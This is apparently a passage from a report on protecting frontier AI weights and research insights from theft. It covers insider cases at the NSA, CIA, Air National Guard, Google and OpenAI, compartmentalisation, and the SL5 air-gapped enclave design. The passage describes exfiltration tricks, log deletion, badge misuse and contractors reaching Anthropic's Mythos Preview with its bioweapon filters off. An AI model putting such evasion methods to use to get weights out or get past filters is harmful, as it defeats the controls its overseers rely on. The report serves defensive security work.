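Universities do restrict access more tightly when an outside body requires it. To get individual-level genetic data from the US National Institutes of Health, a researcher must submit a project application signed by a university official, get approval from a government committee and report back every year. A similar system could cover model weights. But this system relies on researchers keeping their promises, which is reasonable when the main risk is a careless breach of patients' privacy and much less so when a foreign state wants the data.

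### Snowden and the reach of administrators

Formal approval of this kind can fail to restrict the people who run the computers. Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor in Hawaii who worked for a time as a system administrator, gave journalists a large collection of Top Secret documents in 2013. A congressional committee later put the number he had copied at about 1.5 million. His defenders dispute this, and the journalists seem to have received far fewer.

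Most of the documents Snowden took had nothing to do with his work. An administrator has to move, repair and back up other people's files, and on ordinary systems an account that can do so can also read them. The need-to-know rule prohibited Snowden from looking, but few technical barriers stopped him. He also used other people's access. According to an NSA memo to Congress, a civilian colleague typed a password into Snowden's computer at his request, and Snowden captured it.

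Within weeks, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for system administrators. In August 2013 he said the agency would automate their work and cut their number, then about 1,000, by around 90 per cent. Automation reduces the number of people who could copy everything, but it gives more power to the few who control the automated system.

Auditors found that the NSA carried out these plans slowly. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general reviewed seven of the agency's measures for controlling privileged access. The NSA had at least partly implemented four, including two-person access to data centres, though staff had left some server racks unsecured. It had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or the number who could transfer data between systems, and it had not fully deployed the technology to monitor privileged users. In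 2018 the NSA's own inspector general reported that the agency still had not properly implemented two-person controls in data centres and equipment rooms.

The NSA had money, legal powers and a very public reason to act, yet audits still found gaps in its controls. A company that plans to adopt such controls in an emergency should therefore expect difficulty. The audits also show an advantage of government hosts. Inspectors with access to secret facilities found the gaps and told Congress, and AI companies have no equivalent inspectors.

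### Shared code and restricted offices

In *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reported that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository. Five people familiar with its practices said that anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, which are commercial services for code and messages.

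OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither the model weights nor critical details of the models. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The two accounts are compatible, and suggest that OpenAI keeps its weights carefully separated but is looser with much of its everyday engineering knowledge.

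The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. An internal AI tool can also help employees find information that has little to do with their jobs. According to a court filing, the OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device used a staff AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. A host that gives such a tool broad access therefore has to limit each request to what the person asking is allowed to access.

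Some companies have also begun to divide their buildings. Constantin, summarising the *Financial Times*, describes "tented spaces" and turnstiles at OpenAI, where private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Meta's rule follows the agency principle that rank does not give someone access. The rule reduces the chance that somebody overhears a discussion or reads a screen, but it achieves little if the staff it keeps out can open the code from their own desks.

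### Anthropic's three lapses in 2026

Anthropic accidentally exposed internal material twice in March 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of Mythos, were open to anyone who knew how to request them. The system behind the company's website made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private, which is the opposite of least privilege. Anthropic blamed human error and said the files did not involve its core infrastructure or security architecture.

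Five days later, the source code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, also leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported that the company had published about 500,000 lines on a platform where developers share software. An early version of the tool had leaked in a similar way in February 2025. A security researcher suspected that somebody had bypassed the usual release checks. Anthropic denied this. If the denial is true, the usual checks did not catch the mistake.

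In April, outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got in on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the group guessed where the model was from details of Anthropic's earlier practices, which hackers had taken from the training-data company Mercor. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had found no evidence of access beyond the contractor's systems.

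In August, Anthropic gave a fuller account of what was probably the same episode, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to the company's models and used the models outside their assigned work. This access lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and then contained it within 90 minutes.

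Nobody took weights in any of the three cases. This is some evidence that Anthropic's strictest controls work, though nobody is known to have tried to take the weights. The weaker controls were on the website, the release process and the contractors. Even a limited release can involve many people. David Lindner, a security executive at another firm, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the 40 companies Anthropic had chosen.

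### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to academics and others for non-commercial research, and approved applications case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but by then anybody could download the files and pass them on.

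The leaker's identity never became public, so the case does not prove that a university was careless. The weakness was in the design, because every approved applicant received a complete copy and any one of them could leak it. If 1,000 people each had a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping their copy safe, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

The leak also had benefits. Hobbyists soon got the smallest model running on laptops, and many researchers gained a model to study without waiting for approval. In July 2023 Meta let anyone download the successor, Llama 2, and use it for most purposes, including commercial ones. The leaked model was weak by 2026 standards, and a similar leak today could be far more serious. A host can now avoid this problem by letting academics run approved experiments on its own computers, so that they get results without holding a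 copy of the model.

### Why ideas are harder to compartment than weights

A host can keep a model's weights on a few servers, but the know-how for building the model spreads through the organisation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extended RAND's security levels to this know-how in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). They consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways for an adversary to obtain it. The same insight may exist in code, documents, chat messages, slides and several people's memories. Limits on outgoing data do not protect an insight that can be stated in two sentences.

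Some of the most valuable insights can be conveyed with very little information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the attention mechanism in the transformer, the architecture behind most modern language models, which could have leaked through an overheard phone call. They also count the "harness", the software that lets a model use tools, as an insight. By that definition, the Claude Code leak exposed algorithmic insights even though the weights stayed safe.

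The paper illustrates each security level with an imaginary data researcher who needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the choice of training data.

| Level | How she gets her answer | What a thief gets from her account |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens can read | The recipe |
| 1 | She reads the recipe in a secured repository open to all staff | The recipe and other teams' insights |
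| 2 | The recipe team's leader sends her a summary | Her own team's material and the summary |
| 3 | An authorised colleague writes a summary without the techniques; the system logs the transfer and raises an alert | The same, but repeated requests would look suspicious |
| 4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a mark unique to her copy | The same, but investigators could trace a leaked copy |
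| 5 | Administrators pass on her request, and staff bring the summary on a storage device under a two-person rule | Only her compartment's material, with no network path to the rest |

Judging by the Reuters account, much of OpenAI's everyday code had roughly level 1 protection, while the separate repositories the company describes would rank higher. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies can reach level 3 while keeping a recognisable corporate structure. Levels 4 and 5 involve reviews of social media posts, travel restrictions and possibly on-site housing. At level 5, nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once, which is especially hard in AI research because it often depends on combining ideas from different teams.

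The experts disagreed about whether such measures are worth it, though most on both sides accepted that strong security is needed and would be expensive. An intelligence agency already has the buildings, cleared staff and habits that level 5 requires, but a university department could hardly adopt it and still teach students or publish.

### What compartments hide

Each level in the table reduces what the thief gets, but it also reduces what the data researcher can check. At level 1 she can read the recipe and notice a mistake in it, but at level 3 she has to trust a summary by somebody who may have made the mistake.

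General Leslie Groves, who directed the American atomic bomb project in the 1940s, wanted workers to know only what their own jobs required. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge did not know how water affects a chain reaction and were storing uranium solution in ways that could have started one. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed the danger. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, then insisted that the plant's staff learn enough physics to work safely.

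Oppenheimer let his scientists discuss the whole project at regular meetings, which helped them solve problems faster. One of those scientists was Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Stricter limits on what each scientist could learn would probably have reduced what Fuchs could pass on, but might also have slowed the project.

US intelligence agencies later moved from sharing too little towards sharing too much. The 9/11 Commission found that need-to-know habits had prevented agencies from combining what they knew about the hijackers. The government responded by sharing information more widely. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior army analyst in Iraq, was able to copy more than 250,000 diplomatic cables from a shared network.

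AI developers face the same choice when a hazard involves several teams. One team may see a model behave oddly in tests while another knows of a flaw in its training data, and neither can explain the problem alone. Hosts can reduce the danger by giving more people access to information about hazards than to the means of copying a model. Anthropic removed sensitive passages from the public version of its April 2026 risk report but made them available to its technical employees. In the report, the company acknowledges errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Such errors are easier to correct if many colleagues know about them.

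The two-person rule avoids much of this trade-off because it restricts an action while adding a witness to it. A host can also severely restrict who can copy the weights without losing much outside criticism, because few people need to copy them and many more can look for faults by running the model on a controlled system. Insights are harder to restrict without losing criticism, because a colleague who understands a training recipe well enough to find its mistakes also understands it well enough to take it elsewhere.

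## Detecting insiders who steal or leak

Someone must have legitimate access to each secret, however strict the access rules, and that person can take it without breaking in. An insider-threat programme is a host's organised effort to detect people who do this and cut off their access before they take more. It matters most for people who turn against their host only after passing screening.

### How a programme works

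The programme collects signals from several sources. Software on computers and servers logs who opened, copied, printed or sent which files. A stricter form, user activity monitoring, can also record a particular person's keystrokes and screen. Door readers log where people go. Personnel and security offices keep records of complaints, disciplinary warnings, foreign travel and resignations. Colleagues may notice behaviour that software would miss, such as someone asking about a project that isn't theirs. Since 2017, US rules have required people with clearances to report their own foreign contacts and worrying behaviour by other cleared people.

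One signal is rarely strong evidence of theft. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 is stealing secrets, and that unusual downloads are 20 times as common among thieves as among honest staff. An employee with unusual downloads then has about a 2 per cent chance of being a thief. If the employee also has a secret outside job, and such jobs are 50 times as common among thieves, the chance rises to about 50 per cent. Someone has to know both facts to make that connection, but the security office may know only about the downloads and a manager only about the job. The calculation also assumes that the two signals are unrelated among honest staff. They may not be, because honest people who are about to change employers may both copy their old work and talk to a new firm.

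Many programmes therefore have a small central team that can see security, personnel, legal and sometimes medical records. It often includes specialists in counterintelligence, who find and thwart foreign spies. If the team becomes suspicious, it can question the employee, watch them more closely, suspend their access or call the police. Suspending access early limits the loss, but it warns a guilty employee and may harm an innocent one. Waiting may reveal accomplices. A week's wait may be worthwhile if the employee leaks a few documents at a time, but it is much harder to justify if they can copy a model's weights, because a single transfer could give away the whole model.

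### Who has to run one

In October 2011, after Chelsea Manning's leak of diplomatic cables, President Obama signed Executive Order 13587. It requires every federal agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to have a programme to detect and prevent insider threats. Standards issued in 2012 require a senior official in charge, a team with access to the relevant records, monitoring of users on classified networks, and yearly staff training. The order bars agencies from using the programmes to detect or deter lawful whistleblowing. Staff may doubt this protection, since the same logs would show who had gathered documents for an inspector general.

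In 2016, the Defense Department extended the duty to contractors with access to classified information. These contractors must appoint a cleared senior official, train cleared staff, monitor classified systems and report worrying information about cleared employees to the government. The duty covers only the classified work, so an AI company with a model on a Pentagon network does not have to monitor the staff who handle the same model's weights on its commercial servers.

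Companies adopt insider-detection programmes by choice. US law restricts them much less in monitoring staff than in screening them, because employers may generally monitor work accounts and devices if staff have agreed to it. Companies can also act quickly, since a manager can lock an account within minutes and most American employees have no right to a hearing before dismissal. However, executives can cut back a voluntary programme when it annoys engineers or costs too much.

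Universities seldom have insider-threat programmes outside their classified laboratories. Federal research-security rules require larger universities to provide training but not to monitor individual researchers, many of whom work on their own laptops. Professors may also resist monitoring. After hackers broke into the medical network of the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2015, the university system's central office had monitoring equipment installed on its campuses. Berkeley professors protested publicly when they learned of it, although it was meant to catch outside hackers. A system that tracked each professor's downloads would probably meet more opposition. Deciding what such a system should look for would also be hard, because academics routinely send unpublished work to colleagues abroad.

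### Vault 7 at the CIA

The CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence writes software for breaking into foreign computers. On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing internal documents about these tools under the name "Vault 7". The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called this the largest data loss in the agency's history and concluded that an employee had stolen the data in spring 2016. It could only estimate the amount at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, because the centre's development network kept too few records of what users did. If that network had held model weights, the CIA could not have told whether the thief had part of a frontier model or several complete ones.

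The thief was Joshua Schulte, a developer at the centre, and his managers had already seen warning signs. They moved him to another branch in March 2016 after a feud with a colleague. In April he used his administrator powers to restore his control of a project he had left. Managers noticed, warned him and began to take such powers away from developers. According to prosecutors, Schulte had secretly kept an administrator session open. On April 20, after his colleagues had gone home, he used it to copy the centre's backups and then deleted log files.

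The network had met all of the agency's own security requirements, which suggests the requirements were too weak. The task force described daily security practice as "woefully lax". Users shared administrator passwords, there were no effective controls on removable storage devices, and old data stayed available indefinitely. The CIA had been early to secure its main office network, but it largely let the teams that ran separate "mission" systems decide how to police them. More than four years after the 2012 standards, it was still slow to extend monitoring to these systems. Its frequent reviews of privileged users also left out the developers who wrote the hacking tools.

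The agency had an insider-threat programme, but the task force found that poor communication between the medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence offices and line managers had sometimes kept anyone from connecting the warning signs. In Schulte's case, managers knew about the feud and the misuse of his powers, but neither prompted anyone to check what he had copied.

The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools, which was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to export. This somewhat supports the view that large weight files are easier to guard than documents.

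Nobody at the CIA noticed the theft until WikiLeaks announced it about ten and a half months later. The task force admitted that if the thief had given the data to a foreign state that kept quiet, the agency might still not have known. Schulte's first trial, in 2020, ended without a verdict on the main charges. A second jury convicted him in July 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 40 years in February 2024. Most of the sentence was for the theft and related offences, and the rest was for possessing images of child sexual abuse.

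### Jack Teixeira and the Air National Guard

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From about January 2022 he typed out classified information for friends on Discord, a chat service. He later posted photographs of printed documents, many about the war in Ukraine.

Teixeira's colleagues noticed much more than Schulte's had. In September 2022 someone saw him taking notes on classified intelligence. The next month he asked oddly specific questions at a briefing, and supervisors told him to stop exploring intelligence that his job did not require. Early in 2023 another colleague saw him reading such material again. CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"* reports that the Air Force inspector general counted at least four security incidents that the unit had not handled properly.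 The inspector general held Teixeira solely responsible for the leaks but found that members of his unit had "enabled" them by supervising his access poorly.

Most people who saw something knew of only one incident. A few knew most of the story and deliberately did not report all of it, partly because they feared that security officials would overreact. The inspector general judged that if any of them had come forward, the leaks would probably have ended several months earlier. Background investigators also knew that Teixeira had made threatening remarks in high school, but nobody told his unit. He often worked night shifts with little supervision, and the unit had no controls on what people printed.

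Outsiders noticed the leak first. In early April 2023 the documents spread from Discord to larger websites, the *New York Times* reported on them, and the FBI arrested Teixeira a week later. Investigators used existing logs to confirm that he had opened one of the leaked documents and that, on the day of the first news reports, he had searched classified material for the word "leak". The same logs could have revealed his unusual reading months earlier if anyone had compared it with his duties.

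The Guard punished 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty. It removed the wing's commander, and the Air Force gave the intelligence group's work to other units, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). Teixeira at first pleaded not guilty, but in March 2024 he admitted six counts of wilfully keeping and passing on national defence information. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that November.

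### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the systems that run its AI data centres. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he copied confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them to train large models. The U.S. Department of Justice first counted more than 500 files and, in a later indictment, more than 1,000, or about 20 a week.

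Google already had many of the parts of a good programme. According to the first indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), the company logged transfers to cloud storage and restricted network access for employees who travelled to China. Analysts and automated tools compared where staff scanned their badges with where they logged in. Prosecutors alleged that Ding avoided immediate detection by pasting material into the Notes app on his work laptop and converting it to PDFs before uploading it. He also spent five months in China from October 2022, where he helped raise money for a start-up that had offered him the post of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, and he did not tell Google about either business.

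The monitoring eventually caught an upload on December 2, 2023, when Ding copied more files to a second personal account. By December 8, a Google investigator was questioning him. Ding said he wanted evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving, then signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. Google apparently considered the matter settled. It learned of the earlier uploads only around December 29, three days after he resigned, when it heard that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. Staff then locked his laptop and searched his network history.

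They also looked at camera footage from the building's entrance. Another employee had scanned Ding's badge on December 4, 6 and 8 while he was in China, according to the indictment as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. So on the day he signed the statement, the door records wrongly showed him at his office. After he had sworn that the stolen files were gone, he downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, according to trial evidence summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. On December 8, Google could have found the earlier uploads by searching records it already held.

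In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). By October Ding was appealing, and the State Department had sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

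Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If he was right, a well-funded company with extensive logs missed a clumsy thief for more than a year and a half, and a trained spy would presumably have been harder to catch. But Ding's method of pasting text into a notes file would not have worked for terabytes of weights.

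The law also deters theft less strongly at companies than in government. Schulte and Teixeira took national defence information, whereas a company's unclassified weights would normally count as a trade secret. Stealing a trade secret carries at most ten years in prison per count, and Ding's sentence was far shorter.

### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025, with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The offence carries up to five years in prison. The case so far consists of allegations, and the law presumes him innocent.

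Around September 30, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company determined that the device had been there since about September 28 and that its contents were encrypted, so it is unclear what, if anything, it recorded. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, so a recording could have revealed algorithmic insights without any file leaving the network.

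The complaint describes several earlier signals, including camera footage of Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it or join its meetings. Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, lists others. Prosecutors say that before September 28, Alfozan used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where the company's leaders sat. From September 24, someone used a chatbot account linked to his spouse to ask how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card. OpenAI could have noticed the questions about rooms in advance, but many new employees ask where people sit, so the questions look suspicious mainly in combination with the camera footage.

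On October 5, according to the complaint, Alfozan entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, OpenAI's security staff found his unattended bag, which held his identification and a second, similar recorder. OpenAI may have let him return in order to gather evidence, or it may not yet have known whom to suspect. Lacsina reports in *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room* that the company said it had reported the discovery to the FBI and dismissed him. Federal agents arrested him on October 9.

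Prosecutors later added claims about foreign ties. They allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets that Alfozan's wife and infant son used to leave for Saudi Arabia in October, and that Alfozan planned to fly there himself, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. AsiaOne adds that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. These claims don't show that the Saudi government ordered the recording, and Ding's partial acquittal shows how hard such a link can be to prove.

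An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company's recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job". Finding a hidden recorder within two days is a good result. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) took the case as evidence that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. Alfozan already had no permission to be in the room, so if the allegations are true, OpenAI needed a lock to enforce that rule.

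### Comparing the time to detection

| Case | Host | From first known act to discovery | How the loss came to light | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulte | CIA | About 10.5 months | WikiLeaks published the files | Convicted; 40 years |
| Teixeira | Air National Guard | About 15 months | Documents spread online | Pleaded guilty; 15 years |
| Ding | Google | About 19 months | Google caught a later upload, then heard of his Chinese company | Convicted of theft; one year minus a day; appealing |
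| Alfozan | OpenAI | About 2 days | Staff found the device | Charged, not convicted |

Neither the CIA nor the Guard discovered its own loss, despite the agencies' legal duty to watch for insiders, whereas both companies found at least part of theirs. But four cases are far too few for a ranking, and the acts differ. Anybody may find a recorder left in a room, but nothing looks wrong after a file is copied because the original is still there.

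The two government cases came to light because the secrets became public. Spies who secretly pass material to a foreign service can go undetected for much longer. Robert Hanssen of the FBI sold secrets to Moscow on and off for about 22 years, and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency spied for Cuba for 16. The FBI identified Hanssen largely through a file it bought from a former Russian intelligence officer. A state that stole a model's weights would have every reason to keep the theft secret, so the Hanssen and Montes cases may be a better guide to such a theft than Vault 7.

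Detection times for recent cases also look shorter than they really are, because the table includes only thefts that somebody has discovered. Suppose ten insiders began stealing in September 2026, and their employers will catch one within a week and the other nine after two years. In December 2026 the public would know of one case, detected within a week, although the average for all ten would be nearly two years. OpenAI's two-day detection time may reflect this effect as well as good security.

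The sample is also skewed because some cases never become public. A company can dismiss a thief quietly to avoid alarming investors, and an agency can classify the whole affair. The public learned of the CIA's internal findings only because part of the report became evidence in court and Sen. Ron Wyden then obtained it, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. The table includes no universities. They may have little worth stealing, but a host that does not monitor its researchers would also discover few thefts.

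Hosts could get better evidence by testing their own detection directly. A security team could ask a trusted employee to copy a harmless decoy file by the methods that Ding used, without warning the people who monitor the network, and time how long they take to respond. The same test would work at an agency, a company or a university. It would not show how a real thief behaves under pressure, but it would let hosts count the failures that the public record leaves out.

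### Government counterintelligence help

A host can watch its own staff, but it usually cannot see who is recruiting them, because foreign intelligence services, start-up investors and royal courts are outside its network. An intelligence agency that hosts a model can directly use what it learns from intercepted foreign communications and paid sources abroad, while a company has to rely on what the government decides to tell it.

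Companies do get some help from the government. After Google's discovery, FBI agents carried out a search warrant on January 6, 2024, the day before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. When the FBI's director, Kash Patel, announced Alfozan's arrest, he said protecting American AI development was one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. In both cases, though, the company found the evidence first, and the government's known involvement came afterwards. The government may also have warned the companies privately.

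Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives complain that the help is often one-sided, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*. Investigators may withhold a warning about an employee because it could reveal an intercepted call or a source abroad, or because the company's security staff lack the clearances to receive it. They may also want the suspect to keep working while they build a case, whereas the company wants to remove the suspect at once.

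Just Security suggests a screening arrangement in which the government keeps its evidence and passes on only a recommendation, and this could work here too. A few cleared security officers at each frontier company could receive brief warnings, such as advice to look closely at one person's file transfers. The company could then search its own logs for evidence that it can lawfully act on. This would have suited the Ding case well, because Google already had the records and lacked only a reason to check them. Since a tip may be mistaken and the employee cannot contest it, a company should not dismiss anyone on the basis of a tip and should use it only as a reason to check its records.

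## Isolating networks, buildings and model weights

Monitoring stops a theft only if somebody recognises it in time, and the CIA and Google took many months to recognise theirs. Isolation doesn't depend on detection, because it leaves a thief no way, or only a very slow way, to get the weights out. The SL5 draft of March 2026 by Thiergart and colleagues is the most demanding public design for isolating AI models.

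### Where the SL5 standard came from

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, produced the draft. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, describes the task force as its own project in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. About 100 engineers and security specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre firms contributed. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, among others, though the people named do not necessarily endorse the text.

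The task force wants frontier companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding they need it. The first draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves most everyday controls to existing government standards. It is mainly intended for a company close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to gain more from running its best model internally than from selling access to it. This assumption makes the design much easier, because a model that serves no customers does not need an internet connection.

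### An air-gapped network with enclaves inside it

The SL5 network, where both researchers and AI models work, has no connection to any outside network. It can cover several sites, including offices in a city, if encrypted links join them and every site meets the same building rules. Each link needs two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

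Inside this network, the most dangerous models are kept in weight enclaves. An enclave contains the weights and all the machines that have to read them, whether to train the model, run it or study its internals. All code in the enclave must be tested and signed. That rule would be unworkable for automated research, in which a model may write and run thousands of experiments a day, so those experiments run on confined machines outside the enclave. The model sends out its code and gets back the results, so the untested code never has access to the weights.

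A hardware device limits how fast data can leave the enclave. Most security software tries to tell permitted transfers from forbidden ones, and a skilled attacker can disguise a forbidden transfer as a permitted one. A speed limit does not depend on that distinction, and it holds even if an undetected intruder controls the computers inside. The host can keep the limit low by doing more work within the enclave, for example by deleting the model's long intermediate reasoning and sending out only the answer.

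The draft would also require AI chips to decrypt the weights only inside themselves, prevent the computer around them from reading their memory, and resist physical tampering. Commercial chips do not yet do all of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends partly on the computer's main processor, and the manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks. A host cannot fix this alone, because chipmakers take years to develop new hardware features.

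### How long the weights would take to leave

If a model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) and stores each in one byte, its weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them out at one megabit per second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. At one gigabit per second, it takes about 2.2 hours. A careful thief would not use the whole connection, since that would block legitimate traffic and attract attention. The second row of the table therefore assumes that the thief uses only 1 per cent of the connection's capacity.

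| What leaves | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte of weights | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
| The same weights, in 1 per cent of the traffic | 25 years | 9 days |
| A 100-kilobyte research note | 0.8 seconds | Less than a thousandth of a second |

The slower limit protects the weights very well but doesn't protect ideas. A research note explaining how to train a comparable model gets out in under a second, and any limit slow enough to stop it would be unusable.

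A commercial model is hard to isolate because serving its users requires a fast connection. A token takes up about four bytes of text, so one megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens per second. That is enough for about 300 AI agents that each write 100 tokens per second, and a research group could work within that limit. A company with hundreds of millions of users needs gigabits per second, and at that speed the weights could be copied out in an afternoon. The company could divide its customers among many enclaves with slow connections, but then it would have many more copies of the weights to guard.

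Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method only works if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Even at the slower rate of one megabit per second, a model of 10 billion parameters, at one byte each, could be copied out in 22 hours. A thief could also train an imitation on the model's outputs, and that rate carries about a trillion tokens a year. But the enclave's connection leads only to the SL5 network, so the thief would still have to get the outputs across the air gap.

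### Buildings and shielding

Everything on the SL5 network has to be in a "Red Zone" built to a version of the rules for SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), the rooms and buildings where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed shell, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. If an alarm sounds, guards must arrive within 5 minutes where secret material is kept in the open, or 15 where it is in locked containers.

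Computers give off faint radio signals and draw varying amounts of power as they work, and a spy with good equipment can sometimes reconstruct data from either. Red Zones therefore need radio shielding and filtered power supplies, and the racks that process the weights need shielded cabinets of their own. The draft bans all wireless equipment, microphones and cameras. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of the building need hardened, alarmed conduits even if the traffic is encrypted, which is stricter than the ordinary SCIF rule.

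Nobody has much experience of doing this for AI. A typical SCIF is an office, whereas a single rack of modern AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, and its cooling pipes and power cables have to pass through the shielding. The draft leaves open how strong the shielding on the racks should be.

It also leaves open who should approve the building. A government official accredits a SCIF, but under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify the Red Zone. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification would mean much. It may not, because the officer would answer to the executives who are waiting to use the building. An agency could also pressure its accrediting official, but would find it harder to ignore a published standard that other agencies rely on when they share secrets with it.

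### Training across several sites, and other open problems

The rule that keeps each enclave in one building conflicts with how companies train their largest models. In training, groups of chips process different batches of data, and each group works out how the weights should change. The groups then combine these changes before taking the next step. The combined changes are about as large as the model itself. For a one-terabyte model, a single exchange between two sites would take 93 days at one megabit per second.

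The draft requires transfers above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media, so a courier would carry drives between the sites. Some training methods need only infrequent exchanges, such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, published in 2023, in which each site trains alone for about 500 steps between exchanges. A 500,000-step training run would still need 1,000 exchanges, which would take nearly three years at one a day. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that daily deliveries might work for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting scored. This is plausible, since each site would spend much of its time generating attempts, but they present no test of it.

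A host could avoid the problem by training at one very large site, but this would give saboteurs a single target. It could instead allow fast links between enclaves, if encryption devices in series can withstand attacks by the strongest states. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether the devices can do this, and they ask for evidence.

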